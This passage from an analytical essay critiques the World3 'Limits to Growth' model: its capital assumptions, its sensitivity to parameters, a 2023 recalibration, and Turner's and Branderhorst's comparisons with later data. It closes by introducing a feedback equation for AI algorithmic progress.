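| 2080 | 37.3% |
| 2100 | 45.4% |

Humanity's ecological footprint, a measure of the land needed for farming, cities and absorbing pollution, is about 11% larger in 2100 than in the standard run.

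Adding an inflow to the pollution stock, with nothing to offset it, was bound to raise the stock. Guliyeva and colleagues present the run as a proof of concept, and warn that every coefficient could change by a factor of ten. They also left labour productivity, industrial output, land use and resource depletion unmodified, although AI might affect the model as strongly through these as through pollution. In their version, computing does not help to build more computing, make factories more productive or compete with other industries for metals. The study shows that researchers can add data centres to World3, but this is much less than representing the growth of AI.

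### Doubtful assumptions about capital

Donella Meadows, a member of the MIT team that built World3, doubted several of its assumptions, including three about the capital sector: the constant capital-output ratio, the treatment of investment as a residual, and the weak role of labour. These assumptions shape the model's equation for the growth of industrial capital.

World3 keeps the capital-output ratio at 3. If better machines lowered it by 1% a year, it would be 1.8 after 50 years, and capital could keep growing until extraction took 65% of it, compared with 42% at the original ratio. In the standard run's table, industry would then start to shrink with 22% or 23% of the resources left instead of a third. But the more productive machines would also raise output and therefore resource use, so the decline could still come early.

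In World3, investment is whatever output remains after other uses. If consumers responded to a shortage of capital by cutting their share of output from 43% to 33%, and the difference went to industry, the decline would begin with about 28% of the resources left. Other modellers made investment far more flexible. Hughes reports that in a model Wassily Leontief's group built for the United Nations, the share of output saved and invested in the Middle East and Africa rises from 20% in 1970 to 41% in 2000.

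Labour barely affects output in World3. Once all the machines are running, additional workers produce nothing and only lower the average income. In Nordhaus's equation, 10% more workers raise output by about 6%. The Bariloche model also let labour contribute to production. Giving labour a similar role in World3 would alter output, incomes, births and resource use at the same time, so the overall effect is hard to work out by hand. Forrester, Low and Mass were right that such a question needs a run of the whole model.

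### Replacing a disputed relation

These arguments suggest a general test for a conclusion drawn from a simulation. Modellers can replace the relation that critics dispute with a credible rival, rerun the whole model and check whether the conclusion still holds. A rival is credible if evidence or an established theory supports it, not merely because it leads to a more welcome result.

Hughes built a model called International Futures largely for this purpose. It has ten regions and lets a user cut links between sectors, remove limits on resources, or switch between a production equation with labour and one without it. He identified the features that seemed to explain why the world models disagreed, introduced them into his own model, and reproduced the behaviour of the originals. This is strong evidence that those features matter, though Hughes cautioned that it isn't proof, because models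 with very different structures can produce identical results.

For the same reason, a good match with history can't replace the test. World3 reproduces the main trends from 1900 to 1970 and the Bariloche model those from 1960 to 1980, yet they forecast very different futures. Hughes explains that the equations behind World3's crises, such as the effect of a badly damaged environment on life expectancy, have little effect in the historical period. Guliyeva and colleagues write that later comparisons with data have largely overturned the early criticism of World3. Such comparisons can be evidence against the claim that the model is unrelated to reality, but they can't show that it would still produce a collapse with a different equation for technology.

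Leaving a relation out of a model is also an assumption. Leontief's model had no direct link between fossil fuel depletion and economic growth, because the data to estimate one hardly existed. It forecast that world oil consumption would grow 5.2-fold between 1970 and 2000. Hughes thought hardly any geologist or economist would believe that forecast. The test therefore applies to optimistic models too, and to models of AI progress, whose builders disagree about whether more research labour can replace scarce computing power.

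Some of World3's results pass the test better than others. In any of these models, an economy that needs a minimum amount of a finite resource for every unit of output can't grow forever unless that minimum keeps falling. The claim that growth usually ends in collapse is much less secure, because even in World3 continuing technical progress turned the collapse into a slower decline.

It is also better to let someone who expects the conclusion to fail choose the replacement equation, since a modeller may pick one that changes little. Hughes observed that modellers tend to treat a surprising result as an error and revise the model until it behaves as they expect. They seldom invite critics to take part.

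## World3's parameters: sensitivity and recalibration

World3's results depend on its numbers as well as its equations. American Scientist counted more than 400 constants, table entries and initial values in the model, and found no statistical analysis of their errors. Donella Meadows, in a passage that EncycloReader quotes, called some of them "pure guesses" that might only have the right order of magnitude. Several researchers have tested whether small errors in these numbers can remove the collapse. If they can, World3 is a poor guide even to the general pattern of the future. One group has also used 50 years of newer data to look for better values.

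### Numbers that nobody could measure

Some of World3's stocks have no counterpart in official statistics. The model counts resources in abstract "resource units" and measures pollution relative to its 1970 level. To compare these stocks with data, researchers have to choose substitutes, such as fossil fuel use, which leaves out metals, or the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which leaves out pesticides.

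Long delays are also hard to estimate. Checking World3's 20-year pollution delay would take decades of records on both emissions and damage, and some way to separate pollution's effects from those of everything else that changed in the meantime.

Nobody knows the total stock of resources, because companies keep finding deposits and learning to use poorer ones. For energy alone, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) uses a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules and a high estimate of 150,000. The high estimate is 2.5 times the low one, a larger ratio than that between the initial resources in BAU2 and the standard run.

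Turner found a way to check part of the table that determines how much capital goes into extraction. He used oil's *energy return on investment*, the energy obtained for each unit of energy spent on getting it. If machines in extraction use about as much energy per dollar as other machines, the share of capital in extraction is roughly 1 divided by this return. Researchers' estimates for oil range from 10 to 20, which implies a share of 5% to 10%. Turner assumed that about half of the world's conventional oil was gone, and World3's table gives 10% at that point.

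This is evidence for the table, but it comes from a stage when World3's industry is still growing by 4% a year. The decline depends on the much steeper rise in the extraction share later, which no one can measure before it happens.

### Changing three parameters by 10%

Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) reported that changing three of World3's parameters by 10% each in 1975 averted the collapse of world population. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) explains that they varied each parameter slightly to find the most influential ones, then changed several of these together by 10%. Those they changed included three from industry: the capital-output ratio, the share of output that people consume, and the average lifetime of capital.

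The equation for the growth of industrial capital helps explain this. The table below applies it to the two combinations of these three parameters that Heath and colleagues show. In both cases, 5% of capital is in extraction and any change in consumption comes out of reinvestment.

| | Original values | Slower growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-output ratio | 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Share of output consumed | 43% | 47.3% | 38.7% |
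| Lifetime of capital | 14 years | 12.6 years | 15.4 years |
| Growth of capital per year | 4.6% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

Growth is sensitive because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. With the original values, investment adds 11.7% to the capital stock each year and depreciation removes 7.1%. Modest changes to both can cut growth by two thirds, to 1.5% a year. Industry then grows more slowly than population did in 1970 (2.1%), so output per person stops rising.

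With any one of the three changes alone, capital still grows by at least 3.2% a year, faster than population. Testing each parameter separately could therefore miss the combined effect. In *Application of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis to a Large System Dynamics Model*, Inman, Vimmerstedt and colleagues (2018) applied a more thorough method to a model of the American biofuels industry. They screened 140 inputs with 3,525 runs, kept 20 that seemed influential and added three for comparison. They then varied all 23 together in 192,000 runs, which let them separate the effect of each input alone from its effect in combination with others.

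Castro (2012) revived the objection about sensitivity, arguing that simulation models can't justify claims of imminent global collapse. Turner replied in 2013 and again in the 2014 paper. When Turner reproduced the 10% changes, they delayed overshoot and collapse but did not prevent them. Industrial output per person stayed constant for decades before it declined, roughly as the calculation above suggests. Turner argued that the critics had introduced, without acknowledging it, the restraint on consumption from the stabilized world scenario.

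Turner's rerun is good evidence against the claim that the collapse disappears, but it also shows that its date can move by decades, which is a serious problem for anyone using World3 to forecast.

Turner also argued that an oversensitive model could not have matched 40 years of later data. World3's builders calibrated it as a whole to the trends from 1900 to 1970, so an error in one sector would show up in others, which limits the credible combinations of parameter values. But Vermeulen and de Jongh changed their parameters from the simulated year 1975, so data up to 1970 can't be evidence against their version. Later data can, but only if their version and the original differ enough by the time of the comparison.

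Heath and colleagues varied many parameters at once, running World3 a million times with randomly drawn values. They allowed more variation where the original team had used fewer sources. For a parameter based on intuition or a single source, the standard deviation was 15% to 20% of its value. By 2030, population varied by 3.76 billion across the middle 90% of runs, more than half the standard run's maximum of about 7 billion. Yet Heath and colleagues found that more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline. Population kept rising slowly to 2100 in only two of the 100 runs they plotted.

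They inferred the common shape from percentile curves, which is weaker evidence than classifying each run, because a percentile curve can combine different runs in different years. They also drew every parameter independently, and called some of their standard deviations "essentially arbitrary". A larger limitation is that all million runs used the same equations. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes a collapse nearly certain. The stable pattern therefore shows that the collapse doesn't depend on precise parameter values, but not that it would still occur if the model's structure changed.

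Turner's other experiment gave a similar result. Turner kept the extraction share low until only about 10% of the resources remained, to represent better technology for extracting hard-to-reach oil and gas. The collapse came one or two decades later, but it was steeper because industry had used up more of the resources by then.

### Fitting World3 to 50 years of data

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues looked for parameter values that would bring the 2004 version of World3 closer to the data since 1970. This is *calibration*, adjusting parameters until a model's output matches the record. They allowed 35 parameters to change, but not observed values such as the population in 1900.

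They measured the fit with the *normalized root mean square deviation* (NRMSD), which divides the typical gap between model and data by the average of the data:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

If a series averages 50 and the model typically misses by 5, its NRMSD is 0.1. Nebel and colleagues calculated the NRMSD for eight series and averaged the results into a total, giving more weight to series with more accurate data. For population, human welfare and the ecological footprint, they compared the model's values directly with the data. For the other five, where the units differed or the curves didn't line up, they compared yearly percentage changes.

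A computer program then searched for a lower total, starting from the values of BAU2. It varied one parameter at a time between 50% and 150% of its starting value, in 60 steps. It saved the best set for the next round and narrowed the search around the best values, or widened the range if the best value lay outside it. The total fell sharply in the first 20 rounds and then levelled off.

| Variable | Data used | Weight | NRMSD, standard run | NRMSD, recalibrated |
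|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Population | 1 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Food per person | Calories per person | 0.7 | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Human welfare | Human Development Index | 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Industrial output | Index of industrial production | 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide concentration | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.337 |
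| Resources | Fossil fuel consumption | 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | Education index | 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Total | | | 0.3318 | 0.2719 |

The total fell by 18%, though recalculating it from the eight values and their weights gives a fall of about 17%, from 0.338 to 0.281. The recalibrated run still overshoots and collapses, between 2024 and 2030, again because of resource depletion. Compared with the standard run, food production peaks higher and a few years later, industrial output peaks higher but earlier, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing, or on anything the model shows after the peaks.

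### What the better fit cost

The fit improved for five variables and got worse for three. The error for human welfare doubled, and the errors for food and resources rose slightly. When a search minimises a weighted total of errors, the error in one series can rise if the error in another falls by enough to lower the total, and the weights determine how much it can rise.

About 85% of the gains came from industrial output, pollution and services. Nebel and colleagues gave these series some of the lowest weights because they considered the data less accurate. The series still dominated the improvement because the NRMSD is on very different scales for levels and yearly changes. An error of 0.018 for population means the model misses the number of people by about 2%. An error of 1.1 for food means it misses the yearly *change* in food supply by 110% of the average change, which may be a small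 amount of food. After recalibration, food accounts for about a third of the total error and population for less than 1%.

Of the 35 parameters, 21 changed. These are some of the largest changes, with the defaults as Nebel and colleagues print them.

| Parameter | Default | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Pollution delay | 20 years | 116 years |
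| Delay in the effect of health services | 20 years | 38 years |
| Labour participation fraction | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Initial resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |
| Time to notice a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |

The labour participation fraction of 1.02 can't be right. World3 calculates the labour force by multiplying the number of people aged 15 to 64 by this fraction, as the equations in WorldDynamics show, so the labour force is 2% larger than the working-age population. The search evidently didn't cap the fraction at 1, so an impossible number of workers could compensate for an error elsewhere in the model.

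The 116-year pollution delay is possible, but 50 years of data can hardly support it. World3 passes pollution through three successive stages, each lasting a third of the total delay on average. After 50 years, about 98% of a year's emissions have taken effect if the delay is 20 years, but only about 14% if it is 116 years. Nebel and colleagues suspect that the late pollution peak may come from using carbon dioxide to represent all pollution. The long delay weakens their finding that depletion, not pollution, causes the collapse, because it keeps most pollution from acting until late in the century. They acknowledge that the data leave the cause unclear.

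The default capital lifetime of 2 years is almost certainly a mistake, and it makes the change in this parameter look like the largest, a rise of 662%. OpenModelica's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap* cites page 221 of the 1974 technical report for this part of the model, and the standard value is 14 years, which Wolfram also lists. With a lifetime of 2 years, depreciation would remove 50% of industrial capital a year while investment added about 12%, so industry would shrink from the start and the standard run would not show a century of growth.

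Compared with 14 years, the recalibrated lifetime is only 9% longer, which raises capital growth from 4.6% to 5.2% a year. This would agree with another passage in the paper, which calls the changes to the capital sector small. But the table may instead have the wrong label. World3 uses 2 years for the average lifetime of agricultural inputs such as fertilizer, and the abbreviation for that parameter (alai1) is similar to the one for the lifetime of industrial capital (alic1). If the label is wrong, the large change is real but applies to agricultural inputs. Either way, the abstract wrongly lists the lifetime of industrial capital among the parameters with the largest changes.

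The result also depends on where the search begins. Nebel and colleagues repeated it with different initial resources. Starting from the standard run's value, the search ended slightly below it. Starting from half that value, it ended almost exactly at the standard value, and starting from twice the value, it ended between those two results. The last search gave a slightly lower total than the first. A search that changes one parameter at a time can stop at a *local minimum*, where no single change improves the fit but a combination of changes would. Nebel and colleagues say that better combinations probably exist. All of their recalibrations showed overshoot and collapse, but all used the same equations.

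They also tried two other sets of weights, and judged their original choice reasonable because the alternatives gave higher totals. This is a weak argument, since changing the weights changes what the total measures. A modeller could lower the total by giving more weight to population, which already fits well.

A better test would hold back some data, for instance by fitting the parameters to the years before 2000 and checking whether the new values predicted the following 20 years better than the old ones. Nebel and colleagues used all the years for fitting, so the lower total can't show whether the recalibrated model would forecast better. With 35 adjustable parameters and series that mostly follow smooth trends, a closer fit was to be expected. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, warn that a model with many adjustable parameters can become finely tuned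 to one situation and give completely wrong answers when the situation changes. They advise modellers to keep track of which parts represent something observed and which they have merely tuned. The labour fraction of 1.02 is clearly a tuned value.

### The same past and different futures

From the beginning, the MIT team relied on World3's close fit to past trends. A 1972 news release, reprinted in Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), reports that critics thought the equations rested largely on opinion. The team answered that the numbers were good because the model matched actual trends from 1900 to 1970.

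The weakness of this answer is a problem of *identifiability*. A model's parameters are identifiable if the data single out one set of values. If several sets match the data about equally well, the data can't determine which is right, even though each may imply a different future. The simplest example needs only two equations, one for exponential growth and one for S-shaped growth towards a ceiling C. Both start at 1 and initially grow by about 5% a year:

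Exponential: x(t) = e^(0.05t)

S-shaped: x(t) = C / (1 + (C − 1) × e^(−0.05t))

| Year | Exponential | S-shaped, ceiling of 1,000 | S-shaped, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.67 |
| 40 | 7.39 | 7.34 | 6.95 |
| 60 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 148 | 129 | 60 |
| 150 | 1,808 | 644 | 95 |

For the first 20 years, all three curves stay within 2% of each other, so measurements no more accurate than that can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it is. By year 150, the exponential curve is 19 times as high as the one with the lower ceiling. Modellers of AI progress have the same problem when they fit curves to a few years of rapid growth. Heath and colleagues make this point about World3, noting that an ordinary exponential curve would also match the record of population and industrial output.

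An error in one World3 parameter can mask an error in another in the same way. When extraction takes 5% of capital, output grows as fast as capital, and the following three combinations of capital-output ratio and lifetime produce the same growth rate. They therefore also give the same yearly changes in industrial output, the measure Nebel and colleagues used for industry.

| | Short-lived capital | Original values | Long-lived capital |
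|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-output ratio | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Lifetime of capital | 10.6 years | 14 years | 18.3 years |
| Growth with at least 60% of resources left | +4.6% | +4.6% | +4.6% |
| Growth with 20% of resources left | −5.0% | −3.4% | −2.3% |

If those last rates continued, short-lived capital would halve in about 14 years and long-lived capital in about 30. Fitting the other sectors might help to choose between the combinations, because industrial output also affects food, services and births. This would work only if the parameters in those sectors couldn't shift to compensate. Measuring how long factories and machines last would be more reliable and could rule out two of the three columns. More years of steady growth in industrial output wouldn't rule out any of them.

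## World3's scenarios compared with later data

A *retrospective comparison* tests World3 more strictly than recalibration does, because it compares an unchanged old run with later data. Graham Turner made such a comparison and concluded that the world was following the standard run, in which resource depletion causes a collapse. Gaya Branderhorst made another, expecting to confirm this, but found that two other scenarios fitted better, only one of which ends in a collapse.

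### Measures and stand-ins

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, compared three scenarios from the 1972 book (the standard run, comprehensive technology and the stabilized world) with data from 1970 to 2000. The MIT team had calibrated World3 only to data from before this period. Turner measured the gap between model and data in three ways, which Branderhorst later adopted.

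The difference in value compares the two in the final year:

difference in value = (model − data) / data

The difference in rate of change compares how fast they are moving. Branderhorst calculates it over the last five years:

difference in rate = (change in model − change in data) / change in data

The third measure is the NRMSD over the whole period.

Suppose a quantity rises from 100 to 102 in five years, while the model has it rising from 101 to 104. The model's final value is 2% too high, but its growth is 50% too fast. A rate difference of −100% means the model's curve is flat while the real quantity changes. Below −100%, the two move in opposite directions. To allow for errors in global data, Turner accepted differences of up to 20% in value and 50% in rate.

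The two researchers used the following data to stand in for World3's less measurable variables.

| World3 variable | Turner (2008) | Branderhorst |
|---|---|---|
| Food per person | Calories per person | Calories per person |
| Industrial output per person | UN index of industrial production | A similar index, and investment in buildings and equipment |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | Education index, and the shares of GDP spent on education and health |
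| Resources remaining | Energy resources, with a low and a high estimate | Fossil fuels, with low and high estimates from two sources |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | The same, and discarded plastic |
| Human welfare | Not compared | Human Development Index |
| Ecological footprint | Not compared | Ecological footprint |

Some of these measures match World3's variables poorly. A country that spends a constant 5% of a growing income on schools provides more schooling per person every year, but education spending as a share of GDP stays flat. Carbon dioxide has good long-term data, but the result depends on how they are used. World3 assumes no pollution in 1900, so Turner subtracted that year's concentration, about 300 parts per million. Between 1970 and 2000, the remainder grew to 2.7 times its initial level, while the total concentration rose by less than 15%.

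### Thirty years of the 1972 scenarios

The table gives Turner's differences in value for the year 2000. A positive number means that the scenario was higher than the data.

| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | 15% | 5% | −30% |
| Death rate | 40% | −10% | 0% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to 30% | −10% to 20% |
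| Services per person | −5% to 30% | 35% to 80% | 45% to 90% |
| Food per person | −5% | 100% | 25% |
| Industrial output per person | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| Pollution | 15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run is clearly the closest to the data, though its rates of change match less well. They are within 50% of the observed rates for population, births, food and industrial output, but not for deaths, resources or pollution. For services, the result depends on which proxy is used. Turner therefore overstated the fit in concluding that nearly all the data agreed with the standard run in both size and trend.

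In every scenario in *The Limits to Growth*, the world economy is still growing in 2000. Several critics, and the United Nations Environment Programme in 2002, wrongly claimed that the book had predicted a collapse by that year.

The standard run's better fit is also less impressive because the other two scenarios were unlikely to match the data. Both assume sweeping programmes of new technology, and the stabilized world also assumes sweeping social change, but nobody had carried out either programme. Turner acknowledged that the exercise was "as much a test of the scenarios as it is of the model".

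### A collapse due in 2015

*On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* (Turner, 2012) used ten more years of data and reached a more urgent conclusion, that the standard run leads to global collapse by about 2015. The 2014 update gave a more detailed sequence, in which industrial output per person would start to fall steeply in about 2015, death rates would rise from about 2020, and population would shrink by half a billion per decade from about 2030.

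These dates came from the standard run, not from the data. The industrial statistics in the 2014 paper stop in 2007, before the financial crisis. Turner read their slowing growth as consistent with an approaching peak, but it was equally consistent with growth continuing at a slower rate. The resource data suggested a later date. In 2008, Turner had extended the low estimate of remaining energy resources and found that extraction would need noticeably more capital only from about 2030.

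Turner also suggested that the financial crisis might be an early sign of the collapse, since expensive oil could have pushed many households into default at the same time. But in the same paper he gives excessive debt as the immediate cause, and World3 does not include debt. A downturn at the time World3 projects would not confirm the model if it had a different cause.

### Four scenarios and ten variables

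Branderhorst's 2020 thesis used the 2004 version of World3. The thesis added the BAU2 scenario and two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint. The model runs came from the CD-ROM sold with the 2004 book. Most series started in 1990, and where units differed, Branderhorst scaled the data to match the model in that year.

The article that followed counted how often each scenario was the closest fit. To qualify, a scenario had to be within bounds on all three measures for at least one stand-in, though the thesis relaxed this rule slightly for industrial output. Scenarios that fitted about equally well each received a point. Comprehensive technology scored 7, BAU2 6, the standard run 4 and the stabilized world 3. Two of the variables had no qualifying scenario.

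These totals overstate how informative the comparison was. The breakdown below follows from Branderhorst's figures and rules, and it adds up to the published totals.

| Variable | Closest scenario |
|---|---|
| Death rate, pollution, resources | All four |
| Population, birth rate, industrial output | BAU2 and comprehensive technology |
| Services | Standard run |
| Human welfare | Comprehensive technology |
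| Food, ecological footprint | None |

Twelve of the 20 points come from three variables on which all four scenarios tied. Without those variables, comprehensive technology has four points, BAU2 three, the standard run one and the stabilized world none. Two of the tied variables are pollution and resources, which determine whether a collapse happens and what causes it.

The tie between BAU2 and comprehensive technology is largely due to how the MIT team built them. The technology scenario adds inventions to BAU2, but with a 20-year development delay, so a program that starts in 2002 has had little effect by 2020 and the two runs are still almost the same. The technology scenario's good fit is therefore not evidence that the world has developed technology as fast as the scenario assumes. Branderhorst doubted that it had, since the scenario requires pollution emissions to fall 48% below their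 2000 level by 2040.

Branderhorst warns that the scenarios separate significantly only after 2020, and that a few more years of data could change which one fits best. The result contradicted the hypothesis Branderhorst had started with, so in that respect the test was fair.

### Why the rankings disagree

Turner used the 1972 version of World3, and Branderhorst used the 2004 version. To check whether this was enough to explain their different results, Branderhorst repeated the comparison with Turner's version and scenarios.

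| Closest fits, 1972 version | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2014 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, data available in 2019 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Even in the old version of World3, the standard run no longer fit the data best. Newer data explain some of this change, but Branderhorst had also changed several of the proxies for the model's variables, so the rerun can't separate the two causes.

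The gap between World3's pollution and the carbon dioxide data has grown. In 2000, the 1972 standard run had 15% more pollution than the data implied. In Branderhorst's rerun it had 78% more, and its pollution was rising about five times as fast. Compared with data on discarded plastic, the same run had 21% less pollution. A researcher can therefore make World3 look too pessimistic or too optimistic by choosing a different stand-in for pollution.

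The comparison of resources has a more basic problem. Branderhorst used the same curve for the standard run and BAU2 because both start with 100% of their resources in 1900. But the defining difference between the scenarios is that BAU2 starts with twice as many resources, so the amount of use that removes 30% of the standard run's resources removes only 15% of BAU2's. The curves should therefore separate long before 2020.

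The curves do differ in the rerun of the 1972 version, where the standard run had 27% to 45% less of its resources left than the data implied. The 2004 version probably has a similar gap, in which case the standard run should not have shared the point for resources. Correcting the curve would then strengthen Branderhorst's finding that the standard run no longer fits best.

Using the same 2004 version, Nebel and colleagues instead found that the standard run fit the data better than BAU2. Before recalibrating the model, they calculated a total error of 0.3318 for the standard run and 0.3474 for BAU2. They judged the difference small and concluded that the data lie somewhere between the two scenarios.

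This order depends on one variable, industrial output, for which Nebel and colleagues found an error of 0.81 for the standard run and 1.55 for BAU2. Without industrial output, the average weighted error of the other seven variables is 0.33 for the standard run and 0.31 for BAU2, so BAU2 fits better. Reducing the weight of industrial output from 0.5 to below about 0.18 also puts BAU2 ahead.

Branderhorst's result for industrial output favoured BAU2, even though both studies built a world index from the same kind of national statistics. The results probably differ because Branderhorst compared levels since 1990 and the change over the last five years, whereas Nebel and colleagues compared the percentage change in every year since 1970. In those last five years, actual output was still growing, while output in the standard run had nearly stopped growing. A scenario can match the levels well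 but the yearly changes poorly, or the reverse.

Neither method is simply wrong, but a claim that the world "is following" one of these scenarios should hold under either method. So far, the only finding that holds in both Turner's and Branderhorst's work is that the stabilized world scenario fits the data poorly. This mostly confirms that governments have not adopted the policies that scenario assumes.

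### What a matching past can prove

Turner's strongest argument for World3 is that an error in one sector would show up in others, so a good match on many variables at once is unlikely to be luck. Turner concluded that the match gave World3 "a degree of validation".

The argument has some merit, especially against the charge that Forrester's method produces numbers unrelated to reality. But Turner's own results show that links between sectors can hide an error as well as spread it. The standard run had too many births and too many deaths, and these errors cancelled out, so its population for 2000 was almost exactly right.

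Matching a smooth trend is also easier than it looks. World population was about 3.7 billion in 1970 and 6.1 billion in 2000. Continuing the 1970 growth rate of 2.1% a year would have given a forecast of 6.9 billion for 2000, about 13% too many. That forecast includes no resources, pollution or limits of any kind, yet it passes Turner's 20% test for value. It fails the test for rate, because by 2000 its population is growing about 70% too fast. World3 did better on both measures, but passing the value test alone is weak evidence for a model.

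A good fit favours one model over another only if the other would have fitted worse. As an invented example, suppose that a sceptic gives World3's collapse a 10% chance of being right. If World3 had an 80% chance of matching the data up to 2000, and a rival model without a collapse had a 75% chance, the match should raise the sceptic's estimate only to 10.6%. Now suppose that industrial output per person had fallen steeply after 2015 because extraction was taking more capital. If this had a 50% chance under World3 and a 2% chance under the rival, the estimate should have risen from 10% to 74%. Turner and Branderhorst compared World3's scenarios with each other and not with a rival such as Nordhaus's growth equation, so they couldn't show that the data favoured World3.

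The revisions to World3 weaken the test further. The MIT team had recalibrated the model with data up to about 1990 before publishing the 2004 version. Branderhorst's comparison therefore covers less than 30 years of new data, and less than 20 for policies that begin in 2002. The comparison by Nebel and colleagues starts in 1970, so some of their data had already shaped the scenarios they tested.

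Hughes's point that the equations behind a collapse have little effect in the historical period also applies to these later years. Turner calculated that pollution at its 2000 level shortens lives in World3 by only 0.2%, and that it takes 40 times the 1970 level to shorten them by 10%. A match with data at two or three times the 1970 level therefore can't show whether World3 is right about how higher levels affect lifespan. Branderhorst thought that World3 greatly underestimated the harm from carbon dioxide, since climate change would cause a crisis at concentrations far below those that cause the collapse in BAU2. If so, BAU2 may correctly represent pollution as dangerous, but its equations don't represent climate change well enough to show when or how the harm would occur.

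Turner accepted that a match between World3's curves and later data would not fully confirm the model. Either the collapse would have to happen, or researchers would have to establish beforehand that the model's thresholds and damage curves are accurate. Turner's later check of oil's energy return was a small step toward establishing that accuracy.

### Small errors in one direction

Critics can use the same figures to argue that the world has done better than World3's projections. In Branderhorst's article, the standard run has 15% less food per person than the data, a 15% higher death rate, slightly lower human welfare and a 15% larger ecological footprint. Its pollution is 64% higher than the carbon dioxide data imply. But the real world did worse than the scenario on services, by 5% to 9%, and on plastic. Industrial output is mixed, with the scenario 11% below one proxy and 3% above the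 other.

Most of these gaps are within the 20% bound, and they are small for a model of the whole world. But random errors would not usually lean so far towards pessimism. Limits taking effect later or more weakly than in the model would produce this pattern, though the choice of stand-ins could also explain it.

Defenders reply that World3 was meant to show patterns, not exact values, as its developers said from the start. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the model because a curve is 15% off. But some defenders also count it as a success when the model's values are close to the data. Branderhorst, writing for the Club of Rome under the name Herrington, called the close values "a testament to the accuracy of World3" and knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately over several decades. An error of 5% can't count for much in World3's favour if an error of 15% hardly counts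 against it. The pattern that needs defending is growth followed by a fall, and the data so far show only the growth.

### Whether industry has peaked

The differences between modelled and real rates of change are the best evidence on whether the curves were turning when World3 projected they would. Branderhorst's data series ended between 2015 and 2020. By then, food per person was falling in all four scenarios, while the real food supply per person was still rising. Human welfare was falling in the standard run and rising in the data. Compared with one proxy for industrial output, output in the standard run was growing at a tenth of the real rate. Compared with the other, it had begun to shrink while real output grew. The steep fall that Turner had expected from about 2015 had not appeared.

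In 2023, Nebel and colleagues reported that industrial growth had slowed in recent years but that no turning point was visible yet. They saw signs of a reversal in other measures. The Human Development Index started to fall in 2019 and the education index in 2021, and the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. But the Covid-19 pandemic can explain all three changes without any shortage of resources, and Nebel and colleagues note that World3 can't reproduce short-term events of this kind.

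Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025) points out that the standard run has industrial output declining from the mid-2020s, and describes global food production as already in decline. But its charts come from the recalibrated model and compare one simulated run with another, so a simulated peak in 2025 does not show that food production actually peaked that year.

The recalibrated run puts the collapse between 2024 and 2030, so industrial statistics from these years can test World3 much better than those from the previous fifty years. Wars, pandemics and financial crises also reduce output, so a fall would support the resource explanation only if output per person kept falling while extraction took a rising share of capital. Continued growth should count against the standard run, but only if its defenders say in advance how late the peak may come. Turner's experiment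 with cheaper extraction already moved the steep fall in industrial output from about 2015 to about 2030.

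## How AI progress is modelled as a feedback loop

World3's economy grows because industry reinvests its output. In models of AI progress, growth comes from AI systems that help develop better ones. Researchers and computing power improve algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI takes over more of the research. Most modellers accept this loop but disagree about its strength, and a small change in strength can determine whether progress accelerates or slows.

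### The research feedback equation

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of a unit of computing power, or *compute*. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable system with half the compute. Let L stand for research labour, both human and AI. The usual equation is

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and it is usually below 1 because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements are to find once researchers have made the easy ones. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this kind in 1995 to explain economic growth.

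With a fixed number of researchers, progress keeps slowing. If L grows at a steady rate through hiring, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The loop closes when AI does the research. Suppose that L grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Then

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though AI is doing the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also states that progress accelerates only if the returns to research (λ/β) exceed 1. The table below assumes that the first doubling of A takes a year.

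| λ | β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.95 years | 0.61 years | 18.5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 year | 1 year | Never |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | Never |

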